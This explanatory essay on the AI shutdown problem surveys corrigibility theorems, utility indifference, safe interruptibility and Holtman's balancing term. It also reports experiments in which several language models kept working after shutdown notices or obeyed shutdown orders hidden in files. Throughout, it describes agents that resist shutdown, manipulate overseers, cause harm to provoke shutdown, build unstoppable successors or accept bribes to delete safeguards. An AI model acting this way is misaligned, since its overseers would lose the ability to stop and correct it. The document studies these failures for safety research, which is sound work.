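# Why fixes for shutdown resistance can make AI agents cause their own shutdown

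## How valuing shutdown too much or too little goes wrong

The shutdown problem is how to build an AI agent that does useful work and still lets people switch it off. In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goal. Researchers usually write the goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since one action can lead to several outcomes, the agent compares actions by their expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability.

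An agent that maximizes expected utility has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Suppose its goal is to build houses. It can't build any once it is off, so any step that keeps it running raises its expected utility, as long as the step takes less building time than the shutdown would. The obvious fix is to make the agent value shutdown too. But if it values shutdown more than work, it has a reason to cause its own shutdown, either by pressing the switch or by getting people to press it.

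*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes both errors and proves a small theorem about each. The field calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. The paper treats the off switch as the simplest case of correction, a toy model rather than a plan for real hardware. A simple program stops when someone stops it. The problem arises with an agent capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building another agent that has no button.

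The paper traces the default resistance to shutdown to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that this argument settles much, because an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and survival can serve one goal while conflicting with the set as a whole. This is a fair objection to predictions about what future agents will want, but it leaves open the question the theorems answer, which is what happens once a designer has specified a particular goal and payoff for shutting down.

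### Five requirements and three steps

Soares and colleagues asked for a utility function that meets at least these five conditions:

1. Once people press the button, the agent has a reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. The agent has a reason to build subagents and successors (including modified versions of itself) only if those obey shutdown commands too.
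5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

In 2015 they knew of no design that met all five.

In the model, the agent first takes an action. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent acts again, with shutting down as one of its options. The agent assigns a probability to the button being pressed after each possible first action, so it can predict, for example, that deceiving the programmers would make a press less likely.

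The design uses two utility functions. The normal utility is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not fully trust it. The shutdown utility applies only after someone presses the shutdown button. In the simplest version it has just two values, a high one if the agent shuts down and a low one if it does anything else. (The paper assumes that someone can define "shuts down" for a capable agent, which it acknowledges is unrealistic.) Any high value above the low one makes the agent shut down after a press, so the first requirement is easy to meet.

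On its own, the shutdown utility could use 1 and 0 or 1,000 and 999 with no effect on behaviour, because only the order of the options matters. That freedom disappears when a designer joins it to the normal utility. Before the press, the agent compares the two branches of its future, and the level of the shutdown payoff decides which branch looks better:

Expected utility of a first action = P(no press) × V + P(press) × C

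Here V is what the action is worth under the normal utility if nobody presses the button, and C is the payoff for shutting down after a press. The first action affects V and both probabilities, but not C.

Theorem 1 concerns an action that damages the normal goal but makes a press less likely, compared with a default action. There is always a threshold for C below which the agent prefers this action to the default. Theorem 2 concerns an action that damages the normal goal and makes a press more likely, which the agent prefers whenever C is above some threshold. In both cases, the agent accepts the damage to influence whether the button is pressed. An agent that pursued only its normal goal would never do so.

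Some actions of this kind are benign. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that puts extra effort into making a subagent obey shutdown commands, which reassures its programmers and makes them less likely to press the shutdown button. The theorems require only one manipulative action of this kind.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the chance to 0.1, or try to cause one, which raises it to 0.9. Either takes effort, which reduces the payoff without a press from 10 to 9. The formula then gives the following expected utilities for three values of the shutdown payoff.

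| Shutdown payoff C | Leave the button alone (5 + 0.5C) | Prevent the press (8.1 + 0.1C) | Cause the press (0.9 + 0.9C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | **8.8** | 7.2 |
| 9 | **9.5** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9.2 | **10.8** |

The agent prevents the button press when C is below 7.75 and causes it when C is above 10.25. Between those values, it leaves the button alone.

The width of this safe range depends on how much utility the agent loses by interfering. If that loss falls from 1 to 0.1, as it might for a more capable agent, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. A payoff of 9, which was safe before, now leads the agent to prevent the press. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that the less utility an agent loses by manipulation, the closer the payoff must be to the value of the other branch, which is 10 here.

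The range is also lopsided. With a cost of 1, the designer can set the shutdown payoff up to 2.25 too low but only 0.25 too high. The agent bears the cost of interference only if nobody presses the button, which happens nine times in ten after it acts to prevent shutdown but only one time in ten after it acts to cause it. The cost therefore does little to deter the agent from causing shutdown. In this example, at least, rounding the payoff up "to be safe" is riskier than rounding it down.

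*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a blog post that explains the paper, uses a casino to show that the same incentives arise without an off switch. A gambler who wins either $100 or $10 on a coin toss expects $55 on average. The gambler would accept a top prize of $90 instead of $100 if that raised the chance of winning it to three in four, because the average would rise to $70. If both results paid $100, the gambler would not give up a cent to change the odds. Making the two outcomes equally valuable removes the motive to interfere, at least when interfering means giving something up.

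The two values are hard to keep matched because the figure of 10 stands for the agent's own estimate of what it can achieve if it keeps running, and that estimate changes as the agent acts and learns. The paper therefore later adds a correction term that recalculates the payoff.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found the same flip in a quite different formal setting. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies a relative of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent that collects rewards from its surroundings. It defines death as the point after which the agent perceives nothing and does nothing, and proves that for a reward-maximizing agent this amounts to a state with zero reward for ever. If rewards are never negative, and some course of action yields more than zero, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, zero is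 the best it can get, so it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Shifting the reward scale from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to turn the first agent into the second. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here it does because the reward for death stays at zero. No computer could run the agents in these proofs, and Martin and colleagues warn that real ones may behave differently.

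### Why an agent that wants shutdown may do harm

An agent that tries to cause its own shutdown is little more than a nuisance if it can reach the button, because it switches itself off and the designers try again. If it can't reach the button, it has to get people to press it, and they do that when the agent behaves badly. Soares and colleagues concluded that with a high enough payoff for shutdown, the agent might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to shut it down.

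The normal utility gives less protection against this than one might expect, even if it ranks harm very low. If we add to the worked example an action so destructive that the no-press branch is worth 2 instead of 10, and so alarming that people press the button with probability 0.99, the agent prefers this action to the default once the shutdown payoff passes about 10.16. That threshold is lower than the one for the mild interference in the table, because the no-press branch has a probability of only 0.01 and its low value barely reduces the action's expected utility.

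Some writers would nonetheless drop the rule against causing shutdown, and a few have proposed agents designed to want to be off. Thorstad leaves the rule out of his statement of the problem because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. For example, an agent that discovers a dangerous flaw in itself and reports it makes a press of the shutdown button more likely, and most designers would be pleased. But that agent reveals a danger that already existed, whereas the agent with the inflated payoff creates one to get the button pressed, and a payoff simply for being off rewards both.

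### Why not simply punish manipulation?

Thorstad also restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley (2024) that reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a fixed payoff or a loss of utility from interfering. If an agent's preferences meet six conditions, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed when it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and reliably press the button when it has the opposite preference. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. A designer could make it care about tampering by subtracting utility for deceiving people, blocking the button, or building agents without one.

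In theory, this works for the actions it covers. At a shutdown payoff of 7, preventing beats leaving the button alone by 0.3, so a penalty of 0.4 on prevention would make preventing the worse of the two. Soares and colleagues distrust the approach because of the actions it misses. An agent whose goal differs from the one its programmers meant to give it gains if they believe the goals match. A penalty on deception doesn't remove that gain, so the agent has a reason to look for ways of shaping their beliefs that the designer's definition of deception doesn't cover, and a more capable agent will search for them better than the designer did.

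They also object to the search itself, even if it fails. A system that searches for ways around its makers will do harm if the search ever succeeds, and they think building such a system is already a mistake. They compare it to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted a design in which the motive to search never arises. This is an engineering judgement rather than a third theorem, and it counts most strongly against using penalties as the only safeguard. It explains why so much of the later work tries to change what the agent has reason to want instead of listing forbidden acts.

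### What experiments on language models have measured

The agents in these proofs maximize a stated utility function. Language models have no stated utility function, so researchers can test how they behave around shutdown but cannot directly read the payoff. Nearly all of these experiments test for resistance to shutdown.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, each fetched by running the same command. Partway through, the models received a message that running the command again would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction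 put shutdown above everything else. Thorstad points out that this is a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained after the instructions came from one model.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined an earlier round of the same research in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. When they added that shutdown took precedence over the task, it complied in every run, even if the message said that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after the task was complete. They interpreted this as confusion over conflicting instructions, with no sign of a drive to survive. A commenter under the post replied that the theory predicts resistance to shutdown for the sake of an unfinished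 task. The commenter seems right on that narrow point, since the model stopped resisting when shutdown no longer interfered with the task.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader test. The researchers took recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, inserted a shutdown request, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. The 63,000 tests covered seven models, six wordings of the request, and 150 tasks or recorded sessions with ten insertion points each. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to existing software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on a set of real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. Some models confirmed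 the signature but carried on working, and some of those explained that they had work to finish.

Without the signature check, the rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues then tested for the opposite error by hiding shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task. The right response was to ignore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Qwen never did. Stopping too readily is a real fault, because the model is gullible about who is giving the order, but it does not show that the model wanted to stop.

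There is no known published case of a language model working to bring about its own shutdown. That is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone has tested for it. Biyani and colleagues inserted every shutdown request themselves, and they acknowledge that an agent would pass their test if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. An agent that provoked a shutdown request would also pass.

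The closest measurement is of how often models leave conversations. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), researchers gave models a way to leave, such as a tool they could call, and replayed real user conversations. After correcting for false positives, they estimated that models leave between 0.06% and 7% of the time, depending on the model and the method. Leaving a chat keeps the system running, so it is at best loosely comparable to shutdown. The evidence of agents triggering shutdown requests when the reward favours it comes from much simpler systems trained in small gridworlds.

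## Utility indifference and the coin-toss example

An agent that expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running might be given a fixed payoff of 10 for being shut down. It then gains a reason to resist shutdown if it wins a lottery and can expect 50, and a reason to seek shutdown if a fire cuts its prospects to 2. Utility indifference is a family of designs that adjust the shutdown payoff as the agent's prospects change, so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed.

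### Armstrong's original construction

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, with explosives beside it and a person holding the detonator. An AI that meant to defect would normally deal with the explosives or the person first. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would probably not bother, because a plan that leaves the detonator alone is simpler and less likely to fail. The person could then still blow it up.

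To produce this indifference, the designer picks an event X that sets off the explosives and groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Worlds where X does not happen keep their old utility. Worlds where X happens get an adjustment:

New utility = old utility − expected utility if X happens + expected utility if X does not happen

If the agent expects a utility of 0 after an explosion and 10 without one, the method adds 10 to the utility of every world with an explosion, so the two averages match. Armstrong proved that before the event X, an agent with the new utility makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X. The designer needs access to the utility function but doesn't have to understand it, which is much of the method's appeal.

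Armstrong preferred X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays constant and partly to avoid an undefined expected utility. If the AI worked out in advance that X was certain, the expected utility without X would be an average over impossible worlds, and computing it would mean dividing zero by zero.

Another advantage of such an event is that the agent can't make it depend on anything else. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever the agent does. They prove that any constant payoff for an unriggable event makes the agent behave as if the event were impossible, so the size of the payoff doesn't matter. But an off switch is riggable by design, since people are supposed to press it in response to what the agent does.

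### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a button whose probability of being pressed the agent can influence. Without a press, the agent receives its normal utility, U_N. After a press, it receives its shutdown utility, U_S, plus a correction term f that depends on its first action, a1:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

Here E means expected utility, given whatever follows the vertical bar. The first part is a bonus that pays the agent what it would have expected without a press, so it has nothing to gain by preventing one. The second part is a penalty that takes away what it expects from shutting down, so it has nothing to gain by causing one. If the agent wins a lottery, the bonus rises with its prospects. (Koen Holtman's later design uses a balancing term of a similar kind.)

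After a press, f is the same for every remaining option, so the agent does whatever U_S favours, which is to shut down. This is Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper. To see what happens before a press, write v_N for the first expectation in the formula and v_S for the second:

Expected utility of a1 = P(no press) × v_N + P(press) × (v_S + v_N − v_S) = v_N

The shutdown utility cancels, the two probabilities add up to 1, and only v_N is left. The agent therefore picks the action with the highest v_N (Theorem 4), as a normal agent would if it were certain that nobody would press the button (Theorem 5). If leaving the button alone is worth 10 under the normal utility and interfering is worth 9, the agent leaves it alone, however much interfering would change the chance of the button being pressed.

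The agent's beliefs are still accurate, and it may know that somebody will probably press the button, but it chooses as if nobody could. So it would accept a bet that pays a penny if nobody presses the button and costs a fortune if somebody does. A more serious problem is that v_N averages only over worlds in which nobody presses the button, and the agent can affect which worlds those are.

### The coin toss

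Suppose a fair coin is about to land, and the agent's normal utility function assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. The agent can't influence the coin. It can either watch or build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, heads and tails are equally likely when the button isn't pressed, so v_N is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so v_N is 10. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down, but the correction term raises its utility to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

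The coin still lands tails half the time. The agent acts like an investment firm that closes its losing funds and reports the average return on the rest, except that the agent also receives the average utility of the remaining outcomes when it causes its own shutdown.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which implies that the agent won't accept a lower v_N to change the odds of a press. Building the arm raises v_N, and the agent would give up almost 5 units of utility to have it.

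In the mirror case, the agent violates the rule against preventing a press. Suppose someone has already installed an arm that presses the button if the coin lands heads. If the agent leaves the arm in place, no press means the coin landed tails, so v_N is 0. Removing the arm brings v_N back to 5, so the agent removes it.

A tiny arm is fairly harmless, but Soares and colleagues point out that people can play the same role. If the programmers would shut the agent down when they receive news it considers very good, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. If it can't reach the button, it may commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that alarmed people press it. An overgenerous shutdown payoff creates the same danger, but here the danger arises even though the design balances the payoff exactly.

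The same failure can occur however unlikely the good outcome is. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, describes it in a related design that gives a fixed weight of 75% to the branch without a press and 25% to the branch with one. In its example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent arranges for a press if and only if the asteroid hits, so the asteroid always misses in the branch weighted 75%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered replacing the fixed weights with the true probability of a press, and having the agent look for an action that is still best under the probability that results from it. Such an action may not exist. Arranging a press on impact looks good while a press is unlikely, but the arrangement makes a press 99% likely. With the weights changed, it looks better to arrange a press if and only if the asteroid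 misses.

Soares and colleagues compare the coin failure to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the world probably is, given that one has taken them. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", that is, acting to receive good news without making the good outcome more likely. The comparison is loose, because an evidential reasoner with the normal utility alone would see no benefit in building the arm, since building it is no evidence about the coin. The failure arises when the design also conditions on whether the button is pressed.

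### Crediting the agent with what would have happened

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but left the details to future work. The following calculation illustrates the idea but does not prove that it works in general.

When the arm presses the button on tails, the designer can ask what the agent would have received on the same coin result if there had been no press. The answer is 0, so the agent gets credit for 0 instead of 10. Building the arm then scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. If the arm costs 0.1 to build, it scores 4.9, and the agent leaves the button alone. The same change removes the motive in the mirror case:

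| Action, at no cost | Coin results without a press | Score with the correction term | Score with counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | Heads or tails | 5 | 5 |
| Build an arm that presses on tails | Heads only | 10 | 5 |
| Leave an arm that presses on heads | Tails only | 0 | 5 |
| Remove that arm | Heads or tails | 5 | 5 |

If interfering has no downside for the agent, it scores the same as not interfering, so the agent could do either. The fix also needs a causal model that can predict what would have happened without the button press, and the choice of counterfactual matters a good deal.

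Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out a version based on what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns a reward for serving drinks to anyone who wears one. Its expected reward is highest if it gives everybody a wristband, at 0.99 instead of about 0.5. The designer can make the reward depend instead on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

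This version would be a mistake for an off switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that it doesn't suit cases where people want to use the event to control the agent in the actual world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) finds the same drawback in agents whose reward function people update over time. Such an agent may ignore a real update if people would not have made it under the default policy. People often press an off switch because of something the agent did, and the agent would ignore those presses. The repair in the coin example avoids this problem because it uses the counterfactual only to set the compensation, and a real press still triggers shutdown.

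### A button the agent won't pay to keep

An indifferent agent has no reason to compete for control of the shutdown button or to keep it working. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows this with a simple game between a human and an AI. The AI must obey a shutdown order if it passes through a certain state, the button state, but it can take a route that avoids it. There is a one in ten chance that a programming error has given the AI the wrong reward function, and in half of those cases its preferred course leaves the human 50 units worse off. The AI's compensation for shutting down equals the reward it would expect from continuing from the button state.

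The AI goes through the button state, where the human can stop it, if the other route is slightly worse for it. If the other route is slightly better, perhaps because the AI can reuse the button's hardware, it avoids the button, and the human has no strategy with a positive expected result. Carey also considers setting the compensation equal to what the AI would gain by avoiding shutdown, but this makes the AI exactly indifferent, so its choice is often undefined. If the human broke ties, the AI would defer in every button state, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

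Theorem 6 describes the corresponding problem for successors. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to start a construction project and must write the software for its heavy machinery. One version of the software halts the machines after a press. The other ignores the button but works very slightly better. The following numbers show which one the agent chooses:

| Software | v_N | v_S | Correction term (v_N − v_S) | Utility after a press |
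|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

For a gain of 0.01, the agent builds machines that nobody can stop. By Theorem 6, it would do so however small the gain and however bad the shutdown. The cause is the minus sign before the shutdown utility, which makes the correction term larger as the agent makes its own shutdown worse. Arbital's advice is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". For the same reason, an agent that can rewrite its own code won't make an effort to keep its shutdown function.

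Counterfactual credit doesn't help here if it still cancels the shutdown utility. Soares and colleagues thought this problem was harder than the coin problem, because an agent that acts exactly like a normal one until somebody presses the button has to prefer the extra 0.01. A designer who wants stoppable successors must let the agent give up some normal utility for them, and then decide how much. The amount should be limited, because otherwise the agent might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

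Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the later reward, to make the arrangement more stable for an agent that changes goals at a set time. With a button, the agent would expect v_N plus the small uncancelled fraction of v_S after a press. It would therefore have a reason to cause a press if v_S is positive and to prevent one if v_S is negative.

### What causal diagrams prove about indifference

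Later work analyses these designs with causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities, in which arrows show what affects what. A simple one for shutdown looks like this:

Agent's action → human instruction → shutdown → utility

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such graphs to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if its action changes its expected utility through that variable, apart from the action's other effects. The paper proves that a graph allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. The human instruction lies on such a path, so an ordinary agent may have a reason to influence it. The theorem shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and the paper doesn't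 apply it to utility indifference.

Carey and Everitt (2023) do apply it in *Human Control*, and conclude that indifferent agents have no incentive to control the instruction, because these agents plan as if their first action had no effect on the instruction. This seems to conflict with the arm in the coin example, but indifference has two versions, which differ in how the agent imagines that nobody presses the button.

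The 2015 version conditions on the absence of a press. It considers the worlds in which no press occurs, and the arm ensures that those are the heads worlds. Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, imagines instead that something outside the situation sets the instruction, whatever the coin shows. The notation for such an intervention is do():

Score of a plan = E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

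Under do(no press), the coin is fair with or without the arm, so both options score 5 on the first term, and any building cost counts against the arm. The claim that indifference removes the control incentive holds for this version. It holds for the 2015 version only if a press gives no information about anything else the agent cares about, which is not the case in the coin example. By the definition in *Agent Incentives*, the 2015 agent has a control incentive in that example, because the arm adds value only through its effect on the button. If the agent builds the arm but the button behaves as if the agent had only watched, its expected utility falls from 10 to 5.

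In the coin example, the first term of Taylor's formula gives the same result as counterfactual credit. The second term gives shutdown a weight of its own, which nothing cancels. In the construction example, machines that obey the button score 10 + 1 = 11, and machines that ignore it score 10.01 − 1,000. The agent will therefore give up some utility elsewhere to keep its successors stoppable, and the scale of the shutdown utility determines how much. Arbital's page mentions a suspicion that such an agent might misjudge its real situation, because it ignores true correlations between the button and the rest of the world.

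Carey and Everitt also prove that each version leads to safe shutdown under certain assumptions. Their standard requires the agent to obey, to do no harm by shutting down, and to keep its overseer vigilant, meaning the overseer asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse. Both proofs assume that an agent with the indifferent objective will leave the overseer vigilant, which is much of what one would want to prove. For the 2015 version, they also assume that the agent's first action never makes obedience impossible, which excludes the unstoppable machines. For the causal version, they instead assume only that some obedient plan exists. Neither result rules out an agent that causes its own shutdown, because a vigilant overseer may ask for shutdown more often than necessary.

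Both versions fail in another example. An overseer wants the agent to shut down half the time, and the agent can manipulate the overseer into sometimes not asking. Both kinds of agent manipulate the overseer and then obey whatever instruction they receive. The overseer's expected utility is −0.25, compared with 0 if the agent had simply shut down. The agent manipulates because this raises its reward even when the instruction is held fixed, and the missing shutdown request is a side effect.

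Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) warn in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that an agent with no incentive to control something may still affect it systematically. Removing the incentive is enough only if the thing is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They regard proving that a system is stable as an open problem. The overseer in the example is not stable in this sense, because the overseer stops asking for shutdown as a side effect of something else.

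## Three designs that claim to remove the incentive

An agent that plans ahead can work out why it should avoid the off switch, but one that learns by trial and error can come to avoid it without that reasoning, because each shutdown changes the rewards it learns from.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to its designers. But it rains half the time, and when rain catches the robot outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the robot now averages 0.5 for carrying. It therefore learns to stay indoors and sort, although the person only meant to keep it dry.

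In their remedy, when someone presses the button, a fixed interruption policy takes over from the robot's own policy (its rule for choosing actions). The learning algorithm processes the stop as if the robot had chosen it, and must then avoid rating a place lower because of the forced actions taken there. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns a policy that would work best if nobody interrupted it again.

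Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

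Here γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If the robot goes outside and is then shut down because of rain, Q-learning still updates its estimate for going outside using the value of carrying a box, because that is the best action there. Sarsa uses the value of stopping instead, so its estimate for going outside falls over many rainy days.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. In their counterexample for Sarsa, an agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by moving to a place where people interrupt it at least half the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, moving is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 with them, while staying is worth 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, and nobody interrupts it again. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to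 its update rule, which after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proofs require the agent to ignore the button sometimes, which is awkward for an emergency stop. If every trip outside ended in a shutdown, the robot would never learn what carrying boxes is worth. The chance that a press takes effect must therefore start below 1 and approach 1 over time. On one schedule that satisfies the proofs, with its constant at the highest permitted value, a press fails one time in ten on the hundredth visit to a situation and one time in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but gives the agent fewer undisturbed tries. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the chance that a press takes effect can rise faster.

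*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a corridor where the agent risks interruption and a button that disables the interruptions. The agent should walk past the button, and Q-learning does. A designer has to check whether another algorithm will do the same, because the usual explanation for Q-learning's behavior is an unreliable guide. That explanation is that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy while following another. But *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that one way of extending Sarsa, which is on-policy, ends up matching Q-learning.

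All of this concerns what an agent learns from interruptions. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the mechanism that turns a button press into an interruption is part of the agent's program, and no action can damage it. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) therefore treats interruptibility as one subproblem of corrigibility.

The model is also little help in understanding agents that want shutdown. An interruption only forces actions the agent could have chosen itself, so an agent that has learned its task well never does better by being interrupted than by choosing freely. It would have a motive to seek interruption only if the switch provided something it couldn't get otherwise, such as a payoff for being off. The model contains no such payoff, so Orseau and Armstrong's claim that the agent won't learn to induce interruptions is true, but it follows easily from the model's assumptions.

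### Holtman's balancing term

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, puts the button and the agent's reward function inside the world, where the agent can affect both. In the paper's example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each step, it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people decide petrol cars were a mistake and press the button, which changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. A simulator finds the agent's best plan with perfect foresight, so the results don't depend on how well the agent learns.

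Without any correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever lobbying has any effect. If each attempt delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never comes within the factory's lifetime. Holtman then raised the reward for electric cars after the press. In runs where one attempt moved the press by 0.6 steps, the agent lobbied for a later press at a reward of 1.5, did not lobby at 2, and lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5. A fixed payoff for shutdown is likewise safe only within a narrow range.

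Holtman's balancing term replaces the fixed figure with a single payment at the moment of the press:

Payment = future value under the normal goal − future value under the post-press goal

The agent computes both values from the state of the world at that moment. With 19 steps left and γ at 0.9, petrol cars would have brought in about 173 and electric cars will bring in about 86.5, so the payment is 86.5. The payment and the earnings from electric cars together equal what the agent would have had without a press. In the simulations with this payment, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards, and it never lobbied, even when one attempt could have moved the press by five steps.

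Holtman's formula resembles the correction term of Soares and colleagues, which their agent could increase by building the arm in the coin example. Building the arm can't increase Holtman's term, because that term is calculated from the state of the world when the button is pressed, and by then the coin already shows tails.

Holtman tested this by letting the agent swap its usual ten cars for a bet that yields either 20 or none. Taking the bet also builds an arm that presses the button if the agent loses. With a version of the 2015 term, the agent took the bet even when its chance of winning was 30%. With the balancing term, it refused at 40% and accepted at 60%, as an agent would if the arm didn't exist. When it accepts and loses, it still causes its own shutdown, because the arm comes with the bet and requires no extra resources. Holtman counts this as a failure of corrigibility.

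The payment makes up for whatever the agent loses through a press, so the agent has no reason to prepare for one. In another run, a fault was going to disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. The agent didn't, and it produced nothing after the fault. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent with the post-press goal could not achieve a minimum reward. With the penalty, the agent gave up the car. When choosing between two equally expensive options for a second assembly line, it also picked the one it could stop.

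The penalty protects the agent's ability to obey a press, which is different from protecting the button. It also covers only what the post-press goal measures. That goal counts finished cars, so a subagent that kept making petrol engines forever would not trigger the penalty.

### How the button-pressing incentive returns

Holtman proves that the agent behaves as if it had the normal goal (plus the penalty) before the button press and the post-press goal afterward. One assumption of the proof is that the agent's best action never alters its reward function. A large enough bribe breaks this assumption. When a visitor to the simulated factory offered the agent free petrol cars in return for deleting the balancing term, it refused four cars but accepted six.

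Even when the proof applies, the agent's normal goal may still give it a reason to touch the button, and the balancing term doesn't cancel that reason. In Holtman's simulation of this, pressing or disabling the button changed the factory's output for one step. When output fell by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When output stayed the same, it was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. When output rose by 1%, it pressed or disabled the button, with no preference between the two.

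Holtman's answer is to make interference difficult. For example, the agent could need a steady supply of signed permission messages from a remote centre, and people would press the button by no longer sending them. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. This seems a good defence against disabling the button, but a weaker one against getting people to press it, because alarming the staff until they stop the messages might take very little effort. But the balancing term ensures that the agent gains nothing from the shutdown itself, so it would alarm them only as a by-product of pursuing something else.

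Holtman found a stranger incentive when he could not complete a proof without an extra assumption and asked what would happen if that assumption failed. The payment subtracts the value of the post-press goal, so the agent gains if that value looks small. It can therefore build a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects an agent whose reward function contains only the post-press goal. The real agent's reward function contains both goals, so the device never activates in the factory, only in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate its payment. The device thus raises the payment without disrupting real production, and the agent wants the payment early because it discounts later rewards. In the simulation, it built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press.

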